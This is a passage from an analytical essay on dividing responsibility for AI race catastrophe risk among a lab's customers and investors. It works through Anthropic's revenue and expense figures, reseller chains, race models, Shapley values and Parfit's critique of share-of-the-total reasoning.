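| Period | Revenue | Operating expenses | Part covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.65 billion | 36% |
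| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $6.40 billion | 74% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $10.58 billion | 109% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $17.52 billion | 97% |

Investors' share of responsibility would have been minus 9% in the second quarter and 3% in the third. But the third quarter's expenses include a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, revenue again covers 109% of expenses, which puts investors' share back at minus 9%. It would be strange if investors' responsibility for the AI race depended on how accountants treat a donation scheme.

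Counting the money a lab raises, rather than the money it spends, changes the result even more. Anthropic announced investment rounds of $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. If both rounds count toward the first half of the year, Anthropic took in about $111 billion in that period, 85% of it from investors, and the software company's share falls from 0.061% to 0.009%.

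There is a case for including investors' money. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and suppliers may be more willing to sign with a customer that has large reserves. But at the end of September Anthropic still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, which it had not yet used to train models. Counting that money both when it arrives and when the lab spends it would count it twice. Spending seems the better measure of what investors have contributed so far, preferably over several years so that one profitable quarter doesn't reduce their share to zero.

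### Resellers

Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Anthropic didn't name them in its draft prospectus, but it warned that many of its largest customers had no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending. According to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), some investors guess that the two are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding assistants whose makers buy access to models from several labs and resell it to programmers.

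If the guess is right, the spending-share rule assigns almost a quarter of Anthropic's risk to two companies that mostly pass along other people's money. Anthropic's customer base has since broadened. No customer supplied more than 10% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the five largest together supplied about 25%.

Suppose a coding company that resells Anthropic's models paid Anthropic $550 million in 2025 and collected $800 million from its own customers, including $8 million from an airline. If responsibility stays with whoever pays the lab, the coding company has a 12% share and the airline has none. If responsibility passes to the final customers, the coding company has none, and the airline, which supplied 1% of the coding company's sales, has 1% of the 12%, or 0.12%. If the coding company and its customers each carry the full 12%, the shares of all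 Anthropic's direct and indirect customers add up to 112%.

The value-added method that Lenzen and colleagues proposed for carbon emissions gives an answer in between. If the coding company buys nothing except access to Anthropic's models, its value added is $250 million, or 31% of its sales. The company therefore keeps 31% of its 12% share, or 3.75 percentage points, and passes the other 8.25 on to its customers. The airline's share is 0.08%.

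Dividing the airline's $8 million by Anthropic's revenue gives 0.17%, which is too high because the coding company kept part of the money. Calculating the correct share requires knowing the coding company's costs and, in real cases, which models its customers used. Cursor offers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, and Sacra notes that one of Cursor's own models builds on a model by the Chinese lab Moonshot. If Cursor's customers divided responsibility for the labs' risk in proportion to their subscriptions, a programmer who never chose Claude would still get a share of Anthropic's risk. Resellers could fix this by stating on each invoice how much of the payment went to each lab. This would resemble the supplier-specific method in carbon accounting, and it would need the resellers' cooperation.

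Cloud marketplaces need different treatment, even though they handle more of the money. They accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). In these sales, a final customer orders Claude and the cloud company collects the payment and takes a fee, so the final customer is the natural buyer. A rule based only on who pays the lab directly would assign an airline no responsibility for using Claude through a coding assistant, but would hold it responsible for the same use through a marketplace.

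Some buyers are hard to hold responsible under any convention. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. An accountant can calculate these customers' share of responsibility, but the lab would probably rather remove them than report that share to them.

### Which months to count

A buyer's share of a fast-growing lab's revenue falls even if the buyer's spending stays the same. If the software company pays Anthropic a steady $5 million a quarter, it supplies 0.106% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 0.043% in the second and 0.029% in the third. The buyer doesn't necessarily become less dangerous, because the race risk, the other factor in the formula, might have grown as fast as the revenue.

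The effect is very large over longer periods. Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023. Its revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). A customer who paid $1 million in 2023 supplied 2.4% of that year's revenue, but less than 0.003% of the roughly $38 billion that Anthropic earned between the start of 2023 and September 2026. This customer is far more responsible than a company that spends $10 million today if shares are counted annually, but a tenth as responsible if they are counted cumulatively.

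The revenue should cover the same period as the risk. If someone has estimated how much risk Anthropic added in the first half of 2026, it makes sense to divide that estimate by revenue from the same half-year. If the estimate covers all the danger the race has produced so far, the revenue should be cumulative too, because today's models depend on research that earlier customers helped to fund. Dividing all of that danger among one half-year's customers would assign them the earlier customers' share as well.

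Annualised revenue, also called run rate, is a poor choice for either purpose. It projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by the time of a November filing (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*), but its actual revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35.3 billion. A customer who pays $20 million a year has a share of 0.025% based on run rate and 0.057% based on actual revenue.

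OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. Friar put its annualised revenue in 2025 at more than $20 billion, while its revenue for the year was $13.07 billion. Annualised revenue helps investors judge where a business is heading, but as the denominator for a buyer's share of responsibility, it includes money that customers haven't paid and may never pay.

### One lab or the whole industry

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $17.7 billion. A $10 million payment to Anthropic was 0.22% of Anthropic's revenue and 0.057% of the combined revenue. Applying the first percentage to Anthropic's risk and the second to the two labs' combined risk assigns the buyer the same amount of risk only if Anthropic accounts for 26% of the combined risk, which was its share of the revenue.

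A pooled calculation also needs a list of labs, and some labs fit the formula badly. Google, for example, can pay for AI development with advertising revenue. Suppose an AI division earns $1 billion from subscriptions and its parent company adds $9 billion from search advertising. If only AI revenue counts, the subscribers are responsible for all of the division's risk. If all funding counts, they are responsible for 10%, and the rest falls to either the advertisers or the shareholders who could have taken the $9 billion as profit. A shoe shop that buys search advertisements probably doesn't know that it is funding an AI race, and it can't work out how much of its payment does so.

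Chinese labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek raise the opposite difficulty. They publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so other companies can run the models on their own computers. An American business can use Moonshot's Kimi K3 by paying Fireworks, a US company that hosts it, without becoming Moonshot's customer. A lab that gives away a strong model may therefore put a lot of pressure on its rivals while earning little revenue. Suppose such a lab contributes a tenth of the race risk and earns a hundredth of the industry's revenue. A lab-by-lab calculation assigns its few customers ten times the industry's average risk per dollar, while a pooled calculation assigns most of the lab's risk to its competitors' customers.

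### Discounts and free users

Labs charge business customers mainly by the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes, five times the price of Sonnet 5.5. A customer who switches from Sonnet to Fable and uses the same number of tokens therefore spends five times as much. Counting that increase may be reasonable if demand for the most capable models drives the race, but the formula has no term for capability, so a price that was higher for any other reason would have the same effect.

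Discounts are harder to defend as a reason to assign a buyer less responsibility. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic charges lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. Suppose two companies use the same models equally. One pays the list price of $10 million a year and can leave at any time, while the other pays $8 million a year and has committed to three years. The rule makes the second company 20% less responsible, even though its commitment gives Anthropic a more dependable income to help pay for the computing it has agreed to buy.

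Recognised revenue doesn't capture a customer's promise of future spending, because a lab records revenue only as it delivers the service. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that it had not yet recognised. An accountant could count a contract's full value when the customer signs it, but would then have to reduce the customer's responsibility if the contract collapsed.

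Price cuts also shift responsibility between customers. Anthropic estimates that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Some customers received bigger reductions than others, so those who paid closer to full price took on a larger share. Shares would have stayed the same if every customer had received the same percentage reduction and kept its usage constant.

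Free users pay nothing. Advertisers help cover the cost of OpenAI's free tier, but Anthropic has no plan to sell advertising, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Paying customers and investors therefore cover the cost of free Claude use.

If an accountant assigned a price to free use, the choice of price would affect buyers' shares more than almost anything that real customers did. At $20 a month, which Anthropic charges for its basic paid plan, 100 million free users would add $24 billion a year of imaginary revenue to the denominator. At $1 a month, they would add $1.2 billion. Leaving free users at zero is simpler, provided that everyone understands that the result measures payment, not use. Small paying customers also get tiny shares. Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers who pay less than $100,000 a year spend an average of about $230, so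 their average share is less than seven billionths of its revenue.

### Companies on several sides of the deal

Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Amazon also takes a fee for selling Claude to its cloud customers and develops competing models. According to 程, a technology company's investment can come back as payment for computing, and the resulting model then earns the company more fees.

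Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab, the lab spends the whole sum on the cloud company's computers, and the cloud company buys $100 million of the lab's services for its own staff. The cloud company's contribution is $100 million if only the lab's revenue counts, or $1.1 billion if the investment counts too. Subtracting what the lab paid the cloud company brings the total back to $100 million, and would make it negative if the lab had spent $2 billion on the computers.

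The investment bought the lab a billion dollars' worth of computing, which is just as useful for training models whether or not the money went back to the investor. Subtracting the supplier's income ignores that gain, though it looks fair to the supplier. A better convention would count the investment once, when the lab spends it, and ignore where the money goes next. The cloud company would then carry one share as an investor and another as a customer. It would still carry no share as a supplier, because the spending-share rule counts only money that goes into a lab. Microsoft's income from OpenAI, which was close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, would not count.

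An outsider would struggle to calculate any of this from public documents. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' official filings and found eighteen ties, counting Google's shareholding and its cloud contract separately. Both companies named the relationship in only four cases. Akamai, for example, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Anthropic's prospectus didn't mention Akamai.

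### How far one buyer's share moves

The table below continues the example of the software company that paid Anthropic $10 million directly in the first half of 2026. The two annualised figures are based on $20 million a year, which is what the company would spend if it continued at the same rate.

| What the payment is divided by | Total | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Half-year revenue after an estimated $1.3 billion in cloud fees | $15.0 billion | 0.067% |
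| Half-year revenue | $16.3 billion | 0.061% |
| Half-year operating expenses | $17.0 billion | 0.059% |
| Revenue from 2023 to June 2026 | $21.3 billion | 0.047% |
| Revenue from 2023 to September 2026 | $38.3 billion | 0.026% |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $81 billion | 0.025% |
| Operating expenses from 2024 to September 2026 | $50.5 billion | 0.020% |
| Annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, both gross | $151 billion | 0.013% |
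| Half-year revenue plus new investment | $111.3 billion | 0.009% |

The estimate of cloud fees assumes that the 2025 rate still applied. The highest share is about seven times the lowest, and the lowest would be zero if the company resold everything it bought and passed the responsibility on. Some variation is legitimate, because a share of two labs' risk ought to differ from a share of one lab's. But choosing between revenue, expenses and total funding changes the share a lot, even for one lab in one half-year.

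### Settling the choices by convention

A defender of the rule can reply that all accounting depends on conventions. OpenAI's revenue can differ by $20 billion depending on how accountants treat partner sales, and investors still find revenue useful. Carbon accountants disagree about whether to include debt when they calculate a shareholder's emissions, and companies report the emissions anyway. On this view, what matters is that everyone uses the same convention and that nobody picks one after seeing whom it favours.

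This is a good defence for some uses. If one direct customer of a lab pays twice as much as another, its share is twice as large, whatever the denominator. A lab that wanted to rank its customers by responsibility could therefore ignore most of the choices above, although it would still need to count everyone's payments over the same period.

Consistency is a weaker defence when the convention decides which parties are responsible at all. An investor who dislikes gross revenue can subtract the fees and value the company differently. But a buyer who had to pay in proportion to its share would owe about three times as much at 0.061% as at 0.020%, and couldn't reduce the bill by recalculating the share itself. The splits between customers and investors, and between resellers and their customers, therefore need reasons beyond consistency.

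Some conventions for calculating a buyer's share are better justified than others. Counting only the money that reaches a lab removes the difference between gross and net reporting. Recognised revenue is better than run rate because customers have already paid the money or owe it. Dividing a buyer's spending by the lab's operating expenses leaves investors with a share when sales don't cover costs, and measuring over several years keeps that share from jumping every quarter. Resellers should pass on responsibility in proportion to what they paid each lab, keeping a part for the value they add. Labs should report the AI spending of any larger company that owns them, so that the calculation includes advertising money.

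Between the start of 2024 and September 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered about three-quarters of its operating expenses. Under these conventions, its customers would together be responsible for about three-quarters of Anthropic's part of the race risk, and its investors for the rest. If the software company paid Anthropic only in the first half of 2026, its share would be about 0.02%, with or without an adjustment for cloud fees.

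## Whether a probability of catastrophe can be divided

A buyer who covers 0.02% of a lab's costs is responsible for 0.02% of its race risk only if the risk comes in parts that add up. Carbon dioxide emissions add up, and warming is roughly proportional to the total that humanity has emitted so far. A firm that emits 1% of that total therefore causes about 1% of the warming, whatever everyone else does. Probabilities generally can't be added in this way, and the probability of disaster in a race also depends on how the racers react to each other.

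### Why the labs' risks don't add up

Suppose two labs each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the two chances are independent. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the chance that at least one does is 19%. Adding the two risks gives 20% because it counts twice the 1% of cases in which both labs would have caused a catastrophe. The difference hardly matters when the risks are small, since two risks of 1% combine to 1.99% instead of 2%. But adding the risks of eleven labs at 10% each gives an impossible 110%, while their combined risk is 69%.

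This problem has a neat solution. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works with the hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe would happen if it hasn't happened already. Hazards add up over time and, if labs are independent, across labs. If the hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. An accountant could therefore divide the hazard instead of the probability. If one lab has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of them does is 60%. Their hazards are 0.69 and 0.22, so the first lab accounts for 76% of the total and the second for 24%.

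The solution works only if the labs' risks are independent, which is doubtful because the labs train their models in similar ways. If both models had the same hidden flaw and it appeared in the same circumstances, two risks of 10% would make a combined risk of 10%. Either lab could then truthfully claim that its model had added nothing to the total.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that disaster strikes when the most advanced lab's technology crosses some unknown threshold, however close its rivals are. On that assumption, customers of the other labs add risk only if competition from those labs pushes the leader to advance its technology.

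### How rivalry creates risk

Gan's model covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering work of machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for research. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, because a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too. Three racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. These numbers describe a scenario based partly on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real risk.

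The model is more useful for showing how risk grows with the number of labs. By Gan's formula, a lab with no rivals would choose the same pace as the common rule, so the risk would be 6%. With two racing labs the risk is 53%, and with three it is 75%. Gan assumes that the number of labs doesn't change how dangerous the industry as a whole is at a given pace, so the whole increase comes from labs hurrying each other. The second lab adds 47 percentage points and the third adds 22, but the labs are identical and any of them could be counted as the third, so no fact about a single lab determines its part of the total.

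Race risk could even be negative. Slower development leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. If safety knowledge never grows, the extra time has no benefit, and delay makes catastrophe more likely in Gan's model. Someone who thinks that safety research is making no progress might therefore conclude that racing is safer, and that buyers share credit for reducing the risk.

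The amount of money in the industry doesn't determine whether labs race. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger grows as the technology gets further ahead of safety, and both racing and pausing can be equilibria, where neither firm gains by changing course alone. Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result when each firm moderately trusts its rival to be rational. Both firms may stop at once, or both may race until disaster strikes. Customers could pay the same amount in either case, and the risk would depend on what each firm expected of the other.

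### Why it matters which lab gets the money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster, which is 40% if the winner chose 0.6. The teams also have some "enmity" towards each other, from 0 if they don't mind who wins to 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

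Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The second-placed team could overtake the leader by cutting its own safety, so the leader cuts its safety just enough that overtaking isn't worth the danger. The leader's safety then equals the capability gap divided by the enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If customers then give the second-placed team enough money to narrow the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. If they give the money to the leader instead and the gap widens to 0.4, the risk falls to 20%. If both teams improve equally, the risk stays at 40%.

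Adding teams usually increases the risk as well. When no team knows anyone's capability, enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the risk of catastrophe is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. A small amount of money that keeps a third lab in business could therefore do more harm than a large amount paid to the other two.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that a team's position in the race matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who were losing a simplified race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Executives may not behave like people playing a game.

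*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A small subsidy to one developer can make disaster more likely, while a very large one makes it less likely, because a developer whose rivals have no hope of catching up can put more of its computing power into safety. Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rival, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. If it is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often increases the danger. These patterns come from solving the model numerically for many settings and have not been proved to hold in general. They still suggest that Amodei could be right that Anthropic lowers the total risk, even if some extra payments to Anthropic don't.

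If Anthropic removed one percentage point of risk while the other labs added three, the net increase would be two points, and the shares would be −50% for Anthropic and 150% for the others. This division is coherent, but no formula based only on revenue could produce it.

These models differ on which payments are harmful. Armstrong and colleagues leave out time, so strengthening the leader has no downside in their model, whereas speed is the main source of danger in Gan's. A payment that widened the leader's advantage and also brought powerful AI forward might look good in Armstrong's model and bad in Gan's.

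### Averaging over every order

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with causes of death. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives an example in which removing either hepatitis C or smoking alone from a group of people would prevent 60% of their deaths. Removing both would prevent 80%, not 120%, because some of the deaths could be prevented either way.

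Gan separates two reasons why labs race: the contest for the prize, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it adds. The share of the risk reduction attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Removing it second accounts for only 39% of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%.

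That average is a Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the method in the early 1950s. Imagine that the buyers join one at a time, and credit each with the change in risk when it joins. Then do the same for every possible order and take the average:

Shapley value of buyer *i* = average over all orders of (risk with *i* and everyone before *i* − risk with only those before *i*)

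This rule is the only one that meets all four of these conditions: The buyers' values always add up to the total risk. Two buyers who change the risk by the same amount when added to any combination of the others get the same value. A buyer who never changes the risk gets zero. If the total is the sum of two separate risks, each buyer's value is the sum of its values for the two.

Suppose a bank pays a lab $50 million, a hospital group pays $30 million and a university pays $20 million. The lab has a dangerous project that would add six percentage points of risk, but it goes ahead only if it collects at least $60 million. The three buyers can join in six orders:

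| Order | Running total ($ million) | Buyer whose money starts the project |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, hospital group, university | 50, 80, 100 | Hospital group |
| Bank, university, hospital group | 50, 70, 100 | University |
| Hospital group, bank, university | 30, 80, 100 | Bank |
| Hospital group, university, bank | 30, 50, 100 | Bank |
| University, bank, hospital group | 20, 70, 100 | Bank |
| University, hospital group, bank | 20, 50, 100 | Bank |

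The bank starts the project in four orders out of six, so its share is 67%, or four percentage points. The hospital group and the university get one point each, although the hospital group pays 50% more. Other thresholds give other shares:

| Money the project needs | Bank | Hospital group | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| $60 million | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| $90 million | 33% | 33% | 33% |
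| *Spending share* | *50%* | *30%* | *20%* |

If the project needs $25 million, the bank or the hospital group could pay for it alone, and the university's money never determines whether the project is funded. If it needs $90 million, the lab needs money from all three. A small change in the threshold can change a buyer's share a lot. The university's share is 17% at $70 million and zero at $71 million.

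### When the Shapley value matches spending

Spending shares divide the risk better than this example suggests. If risk rises in proportion to money, a buyer's payment adds the same risk whatever order the buyers pay in, so its Shapley value equals its spending share. This also holds if nobody knows the threshold and it is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100 million. The university's $20 million then has a 20% chance of starting the project, wherever the university comes in the order.

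The match doesn't depend on risk rising linearly with total funding. If risk rises with the square of total funding, the three shares are still exactly 50%, 30% and 20%. If it rises with the cube, they are about 47%, 31% and 22%.

Spending shares also tend to be closer to Shapley shares when there are many buyers. Suppose one customer supplies 12% of a lab's revenue, as each of Anthropic's two largest did in 2025, and many small customers supply the rest. For any threshold between 12% and 88% of revenue, the large customer's Shapley share is about 13.6%, and the small customers divide the remainder in proportion to their spending. So among one lab's customers, a spending share often approximates a Shapley share well, provided that every customer's dollar is equally useful to the lab.

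The approximation does not hold between labs. A race needs at least two labs, so if there were only two, neither lab's customers would create any race risk without the other's. If each lab's customers are treated as one party, the Shapley value assigns half of the risk to each group, however much it spends. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been the only labs in 2025, a dollar paid to Anthropic would have carried nearly three times as much race risk as a dollar paid to OpenAI, because Anthropic had about a third as much revenue.

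### The Shapley value in supply chains, and its critics

*Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* (Gopalakrishnan et al., 2021) uses the Shapley value to divide emissions among firms that face a carbon tax or an internal carbon price. The shares add up to actual emissions and are easy to calculate. When each firm's cost of cutting emissions is known only to that firm, the shares also give suppliers a reason to cut. Among all schemes whose shares sum to the total, the Shapley allocation has the smallest worst-case gap between actual pollution and the socially best level.

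The Shapley value is appealing partly because it can resolve overlapping claims. Under the GHG Protocol's rules, for example, the same tonne can appear in four inventories. If each of the four parties would answer for the whole tonne on its own, the Shapley value assigns each of them 250 kilograms. *Network-based allocation of responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions* (van den Ende, Mandel and Rusinowska, 2025) offers another way to divide indirect emissions, using a discount factor that somebody has to choose.

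The most practical objection to using the Shapley value for race risk is that it requires far more information than carbon accounting does. A carbon accountant can start from the tonnes that each process emits. Dividing race risk would require the probability of catastrophe for every possible combination of buyers. Three buyers have eight combinations, including the one with no buyers, and Anthropic's roughly 250 customers who spend $10 million or more have over 10^75. A computer could estimate the Shapley value from a sample of combinations, but nobody knows the risk for even one of them.

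The result also depends on who counts as one buyer. Suppose the bank pays through two subsidiaries, at $25 million each. If the project needs $60 million, any three of the four payers can now fund it and no two can, so each gets 25%. The bank's combined share falls from 67% to 50%. If the project needs $90 million, the same split raises the bank's share from 33% to 50%. A bank's responsibility shouldn't depend on how many subsidiaries it has, and the spending-share rule gives the bank the same share either way.

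Critics can also reject the averaging, because buyers don't arrive in a random order. A hospital group deciding whether to renew its contract wants to know what will happen given what the other buyers are doing, and it can't learn that from an average over six imaginary orders of arrival. The four conditions are reasonable but not compulsory. Caro and colleagues rejected one of them for carbon, arguing that shares should sometimes add up to more than the total.

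### No agreed risk per dollar

Carbon accounting uses average emissions per dollar spent. AI race risk has no equivalent figure, and one is unlikely while estimates of the total risk differ so much.

In a survey from May and June 2026, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if it is rapid. The eight-point gap between the two estimates for 2100 may be the closest thing to a survey estimate of race risk. But competition is only one possible reason for rapid progress, and the respondents may have imagined worlds that differed in other ways.

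Individual opinions are further apart than these medians. LeCun is not worried about extinction at all, while Anthropic's head of alignment science puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a number like this sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is a fair complaint about its precision but no reason to put the risk at zero, and anyone who uses the spending-share formula has to choose some number.

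The risk assigned to a buyer depends heavily on the estimate of total risk. At their autumn 2026 rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $151 billion a year. If a year of racing at that rate of spending adds one percentage point of risk, $1 million of spending carries about seven chances in a hundred million. If it adds a thousandth of a point, the same spending carries about seven in a hundred billion. With carbon, by contrast, an engineer can check an industry average by measuring what a factory burns.

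The ratio between two customers' shares of the risk from the same lab doesn't depend on the size of that risk, so a lab could divide the cost of a $50 million safety fund among its customers without knowing how large the risk is. But customers can't use relative shares to work out whether $50 million is too little, or how much someone should donate to offset a subscription.

Comparing customers of different labs also requires an estimate of how much risk each lab accounts for. When causes interact, their relative shares can depend on the total risk. In Gan's model, the contest's average share of the avoidable risk is 65% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but 44% if that chance is 25%.

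### If the catastrophe never happens

A firm that reports 160 tonnes of carbon dioxide has helped put that gas into the air, whereas a buyer with a share of the AI race risk seems to have helped cause nothing if the race ends safely.

One reply is that buyers share responsibility for exposing people to danger. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still put others at risk, and most people would blame him for it, though less than if he had killed someone. On this view, buyers are responsible as soon as the danger exists, whatever happens later. This works for blame and the duty to reduce the risk, but poorly for compensation, because people who come to no harm have no losses to recover, unless the exposure itself counts as a loss.

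The buyers still wouldn't know how much danger they had created. Suppose an auditor thinks the race risk is equally likely to be 20% or zero, for an average estimate of 10%. If the race ends without a catastrophe, the auditor should still give the 20% view a probability of 44%, and the average falls only to about 9%. LeCun and Amodei could therefore both consider themselves right after a safe century.

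A defender of the rule could avoid this problem by using the best estimate available at the time of payment. Buyers in 2026 would then be responsible for the risk estimated from the evidence available that year, regardless of later luck. This is workable and resembles how people judge the drunk driver. But somebody would have to decide whose estimate was best, and estimates now differ so widely that this decision could change every buyer's figure by a factor of a hundred.

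Responsibility is easier to divide for smaller disasters, which may also be much more likely. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. People could divide the cost of such an event. If Anthropic alone caused $100 billion of damage, the software company with a 0.02% share would owe $20 million, twice what it had paid for the models.

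### If nobody is left to answer for it

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The threat of liability would not be a deterrent either, because nobody could enforce it. In Gan's model, labs race even though a catastrophe would destroy everything they hope to gain.

If most people survived a catastrophe, many could claim compensation, but there might not be enough money to pay them. If Anthropic caused $16 trillion of damage, the figure Friedman uses as a benchmark, the software company's 0.02% share would be $3.2 billion, or 320 times what it spent.

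For the worst outcomes, shares are useful only if someone acts on them in advance, perhaps by charging buyers each year for the risk the labs are creating. The charge would depend on the missing figure for risk per dollar. If racing adds one percentage point a year to the chance of a $16 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $160 billion a year, and charging for it would more than double the bills of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers. If racing adds a hundredth of a point, the expected loss is $1.6 billion a year, and the charge would add about 1% to those bills. If the danger were human extinction, which would be far worse than a $16 trillion disaster, even the larger charge would be too low.

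## A share of the total and the difference one makes

If shares of race risk are only useful when buyers act on them in advance, they ought to help a buyer decide what to do. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that shares are a bad guide to decisions. The first of his five "mistakes in moral mathematics" is the share-of-the-total view, on which each member of a group counts as producing an equal part of the group's result. The spending-share rule is a version of this view that assigns shares by dollars spent instead of equally per person.

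### Two rescue missions

Rising water has trapped a hundred miners. Four people are ready to stand on a platform, and their weight is enough to raise a lift and save all the miners. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people without help.

If all five people stand on the platform, they save 100 miners together, and each has a share of 20 lives. On the share-of-the-total view, the fifth person should join the other four, because 20 is more than the 10 lives that person could save elsewhere. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins them, 10 people die needlessly.

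Now suppose that only four people can reach the platform, and all four are needed to save the hundred miners. One of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. Each rescuer's share is 25 lives, which is less than 50, so on the share-of-the-total view this person should leave. The fifty would then be saved, but all hundred miners would die.

| | Share of the lives saved | Lives that depend on this rescuer joining | Lives the rescuer could save elsewhere |
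|---|---|---|---|
| Five rescuers, four needed | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Four rescuers, all needed | 25 | 100 | 50 |

Parfit considers having each rescuer subtract from their own share whatever their joining takes away from other people's shares. When the fifth person joins, the other four drop from 25 lives each to 20, a total loss of 20, so the fifth person's corrected share is 20 − 20 = 0. A rescuer should also add whatever their joining gives to others. When all four are needed, each one raises the other three from 0 to 25 lives each, so the corrected share is 25 + 75 = 100.

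The corrected figures lead to the right choice in both cases, but they are no longer shares. Each of the four needed rescuers now counts as saving a hundred lives, so the figures add up to 400 although only a hundred miners are saved. Parfit accepts this, because each rescuer does save a hundred people with the help of the others. He thinks people should consider the difference they make, which is the gap between everything that would happen if they acted and everything that would happen if they didn't, and ignore how many others helped to cause the result.

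The spending-share rule lacks this correction, which leads to odd results. Suppose a customer supplies 10% of the revenue of a lab that accounts for two percentage points of risk. Under the rule, the customer is responsible for 0.2 points. The customer then persuades other firms to sign up, which doubles the lab's revenue and raises the risk to three points. The customer now supplies 5% of the revenue, so its responsibility falls to 0.15 points, even though it added a point of risk by persuading the other firms.

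The bank, hospital group and university from the Shapley example show how far shares and differences can diverge. They pay a lab $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, and the lab has a project that adds six points of risk if it collects enough money. The table gives the number of points each buyer could remove by cancelling while the other two kept paying:

| Money the project needs | Bank | Hospital group | University | Sum |
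|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $60 million | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $90 million | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| *Spending share of the risk* | *3* | *1.8* | *1.2* | *6* |

The hospital group's share is 1.8 points in every case. If the project needs $60 million, cancelling would remove no risk, and the hospitals would lose a useful tool. If it needs $90 million, cancelling would remove more than three times the hospital group's share.

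The top row shows a difficulty with measuring responsibility by the difference each buyer makes. When the project needs only $25 million, the three buyers together have paid for all of it, but no single buyer made any difference.

### Acts that do harm only together

In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) describes collective harm cases, in which things get worse if enough people act in a certain way but no single act makes a difference. According to the "inefficacy argument", the outcome gives nobody in such a case a reason to refrain.

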